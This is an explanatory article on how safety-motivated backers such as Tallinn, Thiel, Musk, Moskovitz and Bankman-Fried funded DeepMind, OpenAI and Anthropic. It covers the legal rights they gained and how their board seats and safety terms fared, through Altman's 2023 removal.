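# Safety-Motivated Investors in Frontier AI Labs and the FTX Stake in Anthropic

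## Who the safety-minded backers are and how money enters an AI lab

A frontier AI lab develops the most capable general AI models of its time. The best-known examples are DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three took some of their earliest money from people who thought advanced AI might end in catastrophe. A safety-motivated investor, or donor, is someone who funds such a lab at least partly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Most of these backers funded a technology they feared because they assumed that somebody would build it anyway, and that it mattered who built it and who could influence the builders.

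### Where the worry came from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and that repeating this could leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spread a darker version of the argument through blog posts. He argued that people might be unable to switch such a system off, and that nothing guaranteed it would care about them. No such system existed, so readers could only check the reasoning. Some of those who did were programmers who had already made a fortune. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, has said that he checked such arguments for bugs, as he would check code, and gave some weight to any in which he found none.

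The worry also spread to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that effective altruists came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. They give neglect a lot of weight because they expect the first dollars spent on a neglected problem to achieve the most.

Few people held these views around 2010, and they kept meeting each other. Tallinn spent four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, and he later met Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, through MIRI. DeepMind's founders met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the same circle. According to a Substack *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history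 of DeepMind, Shane Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to MIRI's conference, the Singularity Summit, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

Anthropic's founders shared an interest in philanthropy before they started the company. Kaplan recalls in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that he and Dario Amodei discussed it on a shared car ride when both were doctoral students. Some founders also had close personal ties to funders. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) explained a large grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its own technical advisors and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Ties like these gave donors unusually good information about the people they were backing, but made it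 harder to judge those people impartially.

### The backers

Jaan Tallinn has put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, by Semafor's count, to try to steer AI towards safety. He also co-founded two institutes that study threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. His sincerity is hardly in dispute, but accounts of his history differ. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces his concern to his investment in DeepMind and lists him among OpenAI's early backers. Semafor, in a more detailed account, reports that he had already met Yudkowsky a year before DeepMind existed, and that he offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but never put money in.

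Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Moskovitz is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times article reposted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He told the newspaper that the couple put money into Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and he now thinks that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

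Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a nonprofit, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), a report from the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. He had warned about AI in public for years, but people disagree about what he wanted. He says OpenAI's leaders turned a charity into a business. OpenAI has long maintained that he wanted control of it himself, and since 2023 he has had a competing AI company, xAI. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

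Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, fits the definition least well. He gave money to MIRI early on and spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to the introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. His reasons for backing DeepMind look more like an investor's. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that he was attracted partly because the bet was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he was declining to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. He has since turned against the safety-minded outlook. In an essay with Sam Wolfe, which Fortune (2026) discussed in July, he imagines the Antichrist as a technocrat who appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping authority.

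Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and presented himself as an effective altruist getting rich in order to give the money away. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Unlike with Tallinn and Moskovitz, people dispute how much of his altruism was real and how much of the money was his to invest.

### Giving money to a nonprofit

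A backer can give money to a nonprofit or buy shares in a company. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and took donations. DeepMind and Anthropic were companies from the beginning and sold shares.

Nobody owns a nonprofit, so a donor gets no vote and no share of any later profit. By law, a charity must spend everything it has on the purposes in its founding documents. A donor can restrict a gift further with binding written terms, for example that it may pay only for safety research. A gift for "general support" has no such terms.

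Enforcement is limited. In the United States, it falls mainly to state attorneys general. A donor who feels cheated often has no standing to sue unless the gift agreement reserved that right or a court finds that the gift created a charitable trust, which is property that its holder is legally required to use for a stated charitable purpose.

Large donors therefore tend to bargain for something besides restrictions on how their money is used. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was $30 million over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, also listed it as general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. In return, Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, oversaw safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money itself. It also planned a fuller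 review after three years, before deciding whether to renew the grant. When a grantee hopes for another grant, the funder has influence beyond the legal terms, but it loses that influence once the grantee has bigger sources of money.

A gift can also go to a company. Tallinn held just under 9% of Faculty AI, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments, when he gave it 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in 2018 and 50 Bitcoins in 2020. According to Kahn, the gifts were worth about $434,000 and $316,000 at the time. The money went to safety research, and the firm's founder said it had helped him hire several specialists. Faculty is not a frontier lab, but Tallinn supported it in both ways, holding shares that gave him a claim on its value and donating money that paid for particular work.

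### Buying shares in a company

A private company raises money in funding rounds. Each round is a sale of new shares, and investors label the rounds in order as Series A, Series B and so on. The proceeds go into the company's general funds. An investor who buys shares to promote safety usually has no say over whether the company spends the money on safety researchers or on chips to train a larger model. The investor gets a set of rights, some set by company law and the rest negotiated by the parties.

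The financial right is a claim on the company's profits and on the sale price if someone buys it. Investors in private rounds usually take preferred shares. If the company sells for a low price, these investors are entitled to their money back before the founders get anything.

A company can sell this claim with or without votes. Holders of voting shares vote on directors and on decisions such as a merger. Holders of non-voting shares have a claim on profits and sale value but no vote on general company matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the Class N holders are mainly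 business partners, including Amazon and Google. If one of them sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer can vote them.

Even voting shares may give an investor very little influence. All of Anthropic's Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, and a single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries the other 50.1%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors through another special share.

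The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, so a board seat gives an investor more influence than a small block of votes. Investors who lead a round often ask for the right to name a director. But that director owes a duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, and cannot simply take orders from the investor. A board observer has less power, and may attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote. Moskovitz had this role at Anthropic.

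The last of the usual investor rights is access to information. Larger investors' contracts generally entitle them to regular accounts, and the law in Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, lets any shareholder inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. A right to advance notice is rarer and potentially more useful. Anthropic's trustees have a right to notice before the board takes certain major actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

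Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if the directors get this balance wrong, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Safety-minded shareholders therefore have a remedy that the public lacks. But the legal form probably does more to protect directors who hold back a profitable product on safety grounds, since they can point to the statute if other investors complain.

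### A worked example

Suppose a lab's founders own all 8 million of its shares. In its Series A, the lab sells 2 million new shares at $10 each and raises $20 million. The post-money valuation is the price per share in the round times all shares outstanding after it, so 10 million shares at $10 each give a valuation of $100 million. One safety-minded investor put in $5 million of the $20 million, so she has 500,000 shares, or 5% of the company.

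Two years later the lab is doing well and sells 2.5 million new shares at $40 in its Series B, raising $100 million. The total is now 12.5 million shares and the post-money valuation is $500 million, although investors have paid in only $120 million altogether. Our investor sold nothing. Her 500,000 shares are now 4% of the company, and this fall in a holder's percentage when the company issues new shares to others is dilution. In general, if a round sells a fraction *f* of the enlarged company, each existing holder who does not buy keeps (1 − *f*) of her former percentage:

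new stake = old stake × (1 − *f*) = 5% × (1 − 0.2) = 4%

Her shares have meanwhile risen in value from $5 million to $20 million, but she has less say in the lab. To stay at 5%, she would have had to buy 125,000 of the new shares for another $5 million, as much as she paid for her original stake. If she never buys again and the lab sells a fifth of itself in each of four further rounds, her stake will fall to about 1.6%.

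The founders keep a larger share of the votes if her shares are non-voting. If all shares carry votes, the founders hold 80% of the votes after the Series A and 64% after the Series B. If her 500,000 shares are non-voting, they hold about 84% and 67%. Selling non-voting shares is therefore attractive to founders who want to keep control, even when they trust the investor.

### The cases

The stakes and gifts below vary greatly in size. The smallest sum is Thiel's, which Business Insider, citing the New York Times, put at about $2.25 million. Tallinn gave the size of his DeepMind holding in a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

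| Year | Backer | Amount | Instrument | Formal rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Peter Thiel | About $2.25 million | Shares in DeepMind | Those of a minority shareholder |
| Before 2014 | Jaan Tallinn | A stake of about 1% | Shares in DeepMind (Series B and C) | Minority shareholder, with a board seat |
| Late 2010s | Elon Musk | About $38 million | Donations to OpenAI | No ownership; a board seat until 2018 |
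| 2017 | Open Philanthropy (Moskovitz and Tuna) | $30 million over three years | General support grant to OpenAI | One board seat; shared oversight of safety and governance |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | Led a round of $124 million | Shares in Anthropic (Series A) | Shareholder; took no board seat |
| 2021 | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Part of the same round | Shares in Anthropic (Series A) | Shareholders; Moskovitz a board observer |
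| 2022 | Alameda Research (Bankman-Fried) | $500 million | Non-voting shares in Anthropic (Series B) | No vote on general company matters |

The amounts backers put in grew much faster than the rights they received. Alameda paid more than ten times what Musk gave and got no vote. Whether any of these backers changed what a lab did may depend less on formal rights than on personal contact between backers and lab leaders.

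Additionality is the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. If other buyers were waiting for the same shares, a safety-minded buyer changed who owned part of the lab but not how much the lab had to spend. Tallinn was hoping for this kind of change when he spoke of displacing money that doesn't care. If there were no other buyers, the investment gave the lab more to spend and may have sped up the technology the backer feared. The concern about acceleration is therefore more serious when a backer's money mattered more to the lab's growth.

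Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, by Nolan's figures, and has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Even if investing gave a backer little influence over the lab, the backer could in principle still do a great deal of good by spending the proceeds on safety work. In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name.

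## Minority stakes in DeepMind before Google bought it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Few investors took that goal seriously, but the people around Yudkowsky did, so the founders looked to them for money. The founders also shared some of that group's fears. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that they believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman said the goal was to reduce AI's downsides without pausing its development. Because the founders already agreed with their safety-minded investors about the danger, it is hard to credit those investors with anything cautious the company did later.

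### Thiel and the first round

Hassabis particularly wanted Peter Thiel to invest. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, and Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation. He spoke there in August 2010, mainly because he hoped to get a minute with Thiel. He got his chance at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis, once the second-best chess player in the world in his age group, knew Thiel loved the game and had planned to use it to start a conversation.

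Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million in DeepMind. Hodson says DeepMind raised £2 million in total, so about 70% came from Thiel and his firm. In Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis persuaded him to let it stay in London.

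Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, represented the fund on DeepMind's board. He had pushed for the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, and he flew to London for board meetings, according to Shortform's *#870* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Mallaby.

Thiel, DeepMind's largest investor, had met the company through people who feared AI, but he mostly wanted faster progress. At the 2009 Singularity Summit he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the explosion of machine intelligence expected to follow AGI, would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

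### Musk and Tallinn

Elon Musk invested in DeepMind about two years later. He met Hassabis at a conference that Founders Fund organised, and Hassabis then visited SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Over lunch, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them there, which Musk had not considered. Metz and colleagues report that he soon invested to be closer to the creation of the technology, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

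Jaan Tallinn's fund did not invest in DeepMind's Series A but built up a 1% stake over the next two rounds. Tallinn is sometimes described as one of the company's original funders, which he has corrected. He told the podcast host Steve Hsu in April 2026 that he had known Hassabis since about 2011, so he probably invested between then and the sale.

Musk wanted to watch the technology up close, and Tallinn wanted to take the place of investors who did not care about the risk. Neither plan required much formal power. Semafor lists Tallinn as a board member, which would have given him far better access than a 1% holder normally gets. But the founders always held a board majority, according to a DeepMind spokesperson quoted by Pulse, so neither he nor Nosek could have outvoted them.

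### Why the founders sold

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Accounts differ on why he changed his mind.

Metz and colleagues point to the price of researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students auctioned themselves to the technology industry. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon had to drop out, and Google won at $44 million. The LessWrong *Book Review* of Mallaby's history puts more weight on DeepMind's own finances. Thiel had stopped investing, money was getting tight, and Hassabis resented the time he spent raising it. Hodson disagrees, reporting that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games.

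The first two explanations are linked, since a lab that has to match Google's salaries spends its cash quickly. Hodson may well be right that DeepMind was in no immediate danger in 2013. But by 2017 its staff alone cost £200 million a year, a hundred times what it had raised at the start, and revenue from games seems unlikely to have covered that.

At least three buyers were interested in DeepMind. Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did. Musk also tried to buy the company, saying he wanted to safeguard it for humanity. According to the *Book Review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, while it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel. Musk, who opposed the sale to Google, may have helped bring it about by boasting about his DeepMind investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

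### What a small shareholder could do about it

The UK's company register shows who owned DeepMind when Google bought it. The table combines the share counts that Pulse took from the register with Tallinn's estimate of his stake, and gives the value of each holding assuming a total sale price of $650 million.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
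| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 160,000 | About 1% | $6.5 million |

Founders Fund owned more of DeepMind than any one of the three founders, but less than their combined stake of about 31%. Pulse states that the fund owned more than all three founders.

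A small shareholder in a British company has little power to stop its sale. Each shareholder can in principle refuse to sell, but a bidder that has bought 90% of the shares it offered to buy can force the remaining holders to sell at the same price. The bidder can also propose a scheme that binds every shareholder if holders of 75% of the voted shares agree and a court approves it. Investors in start-ups also usually sign a "drag-along" clause, which obliges them to sell if an agreed majority wants to.

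Musk and Tallinn together held about 4%, too little to block any of these routes and less than the 5% that shareholders need to demand a general meeting. They could argue with the founders, and Musk could make a rival bid, but refusing to sell would at most have caused a delay.

Founders Fund was the only outside investor large enough to obstruct the sale. Unless it had signed away the right, it could have refused to sell and kept Google well below 90%. If its shares carried ordinary votes, it could also have defeated a court-approved scheme. But the fund had its own investors to repay, Thiel was no longer willing to put more money in, and it had less interest than any other outside investor in obstructing the sale on safety grounds.

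The founders had bargaining power beyond their shareholdings. Google was mainly buying a team that would have been worth much less without them, so they could ask for promises that no investor with 1% or 3% could have obtained.

### What Google paid

Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 without giving a price. Prices in early press reports ranged from about $400 million to more than $500 million. Later, Hodson gave a figure of $600 million, and Metz and colleagues gave $650 million.

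The higher figure best fits Hassabis's reported proceeds. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book, puts them at $136 million, exactly what his registered shares would have fetched at $650 million. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because someone may have calculated the $136 million from the same share count and price.

### The safety terms

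According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Google accepted these conditions, but Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not, which is one reason his larger offer failed. The *Book Review* gives another reason: Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

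Hodson reports a much stronger arrangement, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted and the two companies signed in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. Google would therefore have owned DeepMind without being able to take control of that technology on its own.

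The evidence for these terms is uneven. The ethics board certainly existed. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* shows that Hassabis was openly setting it up in 2014, and three people described its first meeting to Metz and colleagues. Hassabis also spoke about the military restriction in interviews after the sale. The claim that the board had legal control of AGI is less certain because it comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about it. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how it defined AGI, whether the promises expired, or who could sue if Google broke them.

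None of these accounts credits an investor with the terms. According to the *Book Review*, Suleyman pressed hardest among DeepMind's leaders for the ethics board.

### The ethics board

The board first met on 14 August 2015, a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk had lost his shares when Google bought the company, but he still attended, as did Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Both men went on to back OpenAI, which started a few months later. Mallaby writes that they used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross Hassabis. His account is sympathetic to Hassabis, but the meeting does show a weakness in this kind of oversight, since the people who cared enough about AGI to sit on such a board were also likely to want a lab of their own.

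DeepMind never published a list of the board's members. One of Hodson's sources told him that all three founders were on it. Their membership may have helped protect the company from Google, but it would have done little to protect the public if DeepMind itself acted harmfully.

Google soon showed that it could reorganise at least the outer parts of DeepMind. In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which built software to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse, and appointed an independent panel to review its work. He promised that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. Mike Bracken, a panel member, had already resigned in 2017 over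 concerns that the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. Its chair, Julian Huppert, defended it on the grounds that members could speak freely in public, but they could do little else because they had none of the powers of company directors.

### The attempt to win independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. One idea was a form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarises the story, which the Wall Street Journal broke that May. By then it was unclear what had become of the ethics board, and a council of mostly Google executives was reviewing the ethics of DeepMind's work.

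If the 2014 contract had been as strong as Hodson's source believed, the founders would have had less reason to spend years asking for more. Perhaps they wanted protection for all their research, while the contract covered only a finished AGI. They may also have doubted that they could enforce it against a parent company that funded them. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and its income came mostly from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

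Much of DeepMind's freedom had depended on Page's sympathy and on the researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, which made it risky for Google to push him too hard. But the *Book Review* describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, then Google's chief executive, when Google's founders were no longer active enough to make up for it. Pichai also became chief executive of Alphabet in 2019, and Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at Google around the same time.

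In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presents the merger as an attempt to speed up progress and stop Google from falling behind. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, now builds Google's main commercial models.

Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Pichai. Hassabis wrote in his memo to staff that AGI felt "close at hand". The Ethics Board was supposed to take control at that point, but there is no public sign that it still exists.

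### Military work

Google's policy on military work first moved towards DeepMind's condition and then away from it. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-signed the blog post announcing the new principles and arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

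Google DeepMind develops Gemini, so this is hard to reconcile with a ban on any military use of DeepMind's technology. Google might argue that the ban covered only technology DeepMind built before the merger, or that the parties had since agreed to drop it. Without the text of the contract, outsiders can't tell whether Google broke its promise or the promise no longer applied. Either way, the restriction no longer keeps Gemini, the lab's most important product, away from the military.

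### What the investors got out of it

Hodson reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000%. Tallinn's stake was worth far less, perhaps $6 million. That was useful money for the small field of AI safety at the time, but trivial next to the $10 billion that Google put into DeepMind's research over the following decade, according to Shortform's summary.

The stakes also gave the investors access to the founders, some of which lasted. Tallinn still speaks of Hassabis with respect, though he told Hsu he does not think he can make any of the AI companies do something it does not want to. Musk got a place at the ethics board's first meeting.

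Tallinn also told Hsu about a strategy that Hassabis had followed for a while. DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, then at some point stop and use that lead to make AI safer. An investor who believed in this plan had a good reason to help DeepMind get ahead. But the plan could work only if no rival was close behind, and Tallinn says it failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared. Musk had helped start OpenAI and later founded xAI, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round.

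## Donations to OpenAI and the board seat that came with one of them

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind, relied on donations at first. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk later told a jury he had been worried about AI safety and had not wanted companies like Google to have sole control of the technology.

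### Pledges and cash

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would make them sound hopeless. He urged them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever nobody else provided, as OpenAI (2024) recounts in a statement about its dispute with him. The founders announced $1 billion in commitments but said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

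In a filing in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at roughly $133.2 million, about 13% of the amount pledged. Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had given $100 million, but under oath in 2026 he put the figure at $38 million, a little under 30% of the contributions OpenAI reported. His cash reached OpenAI through other charities, mainly donor-advised funds. These funds legally own the money as soon as a donor pays it in, which became important when he sued.

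Musk gave in quarterly instalments, which he suspended in 2017 while he and the other founders were negotiating over a possible for-profit company. He wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The suspension left OpenAI with very little cash until Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Withholding money was the strongest pressure Musk could apply as a donor, but it failed to win him control because another donor was willing to step in. He left the board in February 2018.

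OpenAI was still short of money in 2018. It hoped to raise $100 million that year but got slightly under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, and it spent $51 million, according to Fortune (2026). The Verge's list of major donors includes Hoffman's foundation, Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, Amazon Web Services, and Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures. It also includes Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research, four years before Alameda bought its Anthropic shares.

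Jaan Tallinn probably gave OpenAI nothing, as Semafor reported, although OpenAI (2018) listed him among its new donors. He may have pledged money and never paid it. The announcement didn't include amounts, so it doesn't show whether he gave any money.

### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI raised. OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the three-year general grant and the board seat for Holden Karnofsky.

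Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a lab that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, but Google already owned DeepMind. It expected such labs to decide whether safety research became a respectable career, and to shape policy debates if transformative AI began to seem near.

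Open Philanthropy justified such a large grant by a small chance of a very large effect. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risks. Nobody could plan ten years ahead in this field, so a close relationship with OpenAI seemed more valuable than any particular piece of research.

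At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought labs might need to keep major breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents and misuse. Open Philanthropy believed OpenAI had since moved towards this view and expected their different starting points to lead to useful debate. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and for analysis of future policy problems.

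Besides Dario Amodei, Open Philanthropy disclosed a tie to Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher who advised it on technical questions and lived in Karnofsky's house. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates largely based on its technical advisors' views, and two of those advisors worked at OpenAI. They turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance, but they were badly placed to judge whether it would stay true to its mission.

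The grant drew criticism at once. Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. For comparison, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years that October (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). Hoffman argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else in exchange for the seat, which he thought was an endorsement from the best-known funder of AI safety.

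The tax filings show that $30 million was not a minor sum for OpenAI, though it looked like one next to the $1 billion in announced pledges. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary financial reason to accept the terms. That weakens Hoffman's inference, but his worry about endorsement doesn't depend on it, because a grant that matters to the recipient's budget can also reassure safety-minded researchers who are wondering whether to work there.

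### What one director could do

Open Philanthropy got more for its money than Musk did in one respect. Its grant came with a board seat, which gave Karnofsky a vote, a right to information and a shared responsibility for overseeing safety. Musk acknowledged at trial that no contract set the terms of his gifts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). When Musk left, Karnofsky was one of four directors, and the other three were founders.

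His share of the votes soon shrank as the board grew. In March 2019, when OpenAI announced that it was creating a for-profit subsidiary, its blog listed eight directors, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which is based on tax filings and old web pages. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, and Fortune (2025) explains that Microsoft and other backers would not donate that much. The subsidiary could sell them a share of future profits, capped at 100 times their investment for the first investors. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the subsidiary.

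Karnofsky could question this plan, vote against it or resign in protest, but he could not block it alone. No public record shows how he voted. He may well have been in favour, since a cap on profits and control by a nonprofit board were stronger protections than any ordinary company offered. Tasha McCauley, who had joined the board in November 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors.

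Karnofsky also had a personal interest in the outcome. His wife, Daniela Amodei, took a job at OpenAI after the grant, and he has disclosed a financial interest in the company through her.

The new structure reduced Open Philanthropy's financial influence over OpenAI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's entire grant, so the prospect of a renewal could no longer do much to influence OpenAI's plans. The nonprofit also shrank as its work moved to the subsidiary. Its spending fell to $3.3 million in 2019, and by 2024 it was receiving just $4,433 a year in contributions.

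Before Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to start Anthropic, they asked the board to push Altman out and failed, according to a New York Times report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Karnofsky was still a director and was very close to the people complaining. This may have made it harder for him to act, because other directors could reasonably have doubted his impartiality.

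### Who followed Karnofsky

Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing the potential conflict with his wife's new company. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to succeed him, which is plausible, but nobody has produced a document that shows it.

It is also doubtful that Karnofsky could pass the seat on. Loeber treated it as permanent, but a reader commented under his article that the arrangement had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have suggested Toner but not imposed her. Karnofsky said in a podcast interview that the grant got Open Philanthropy a seat "for a few years", which fits the reader's version better. Toner was therefore probably an ordinary director by 2021, accepted by the rest of the board.

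McCauley's connection is weaker still. She and Toner both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. This shows only that McCauley moved in the same circles, though Loeber considers the tie close enough to make their votes predictable. She joined OpenAI's board while Karnofsky was still on it, but no public evidence connects her appointment to the grant.

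| Director in November 2023 | Joined the board | Connection to the grant or the funder | Part in Altman's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015 | Helped lead the recipient | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | By 2017 | Helped lead the recipient | Lost his seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | By 2017 | Helped lead the recipient | Voted for it, then changed sides |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | None known | Voted for it |
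| Tasha McCauley | 2018 | Advised a group that Open Philanthropy funded | Voted for it |
| Helen Toner | 2021 | Former employee of Open Philanthropy | Voted for it |

Musk had no right to a board seat after 2018, but he had his own informal channel to OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that after he left she asked him whether to stay close to OpenAI's founders "to keep information flowing", and that he said yes, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Knowing a director may have worked about as well as a formal agreement for finding out what went on inside OpenAI.

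### The removal of Sam Altman

By the autumn of 2023 the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Reid Hoffman, Zilis and former congressman Will Hurd had left that year, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board.

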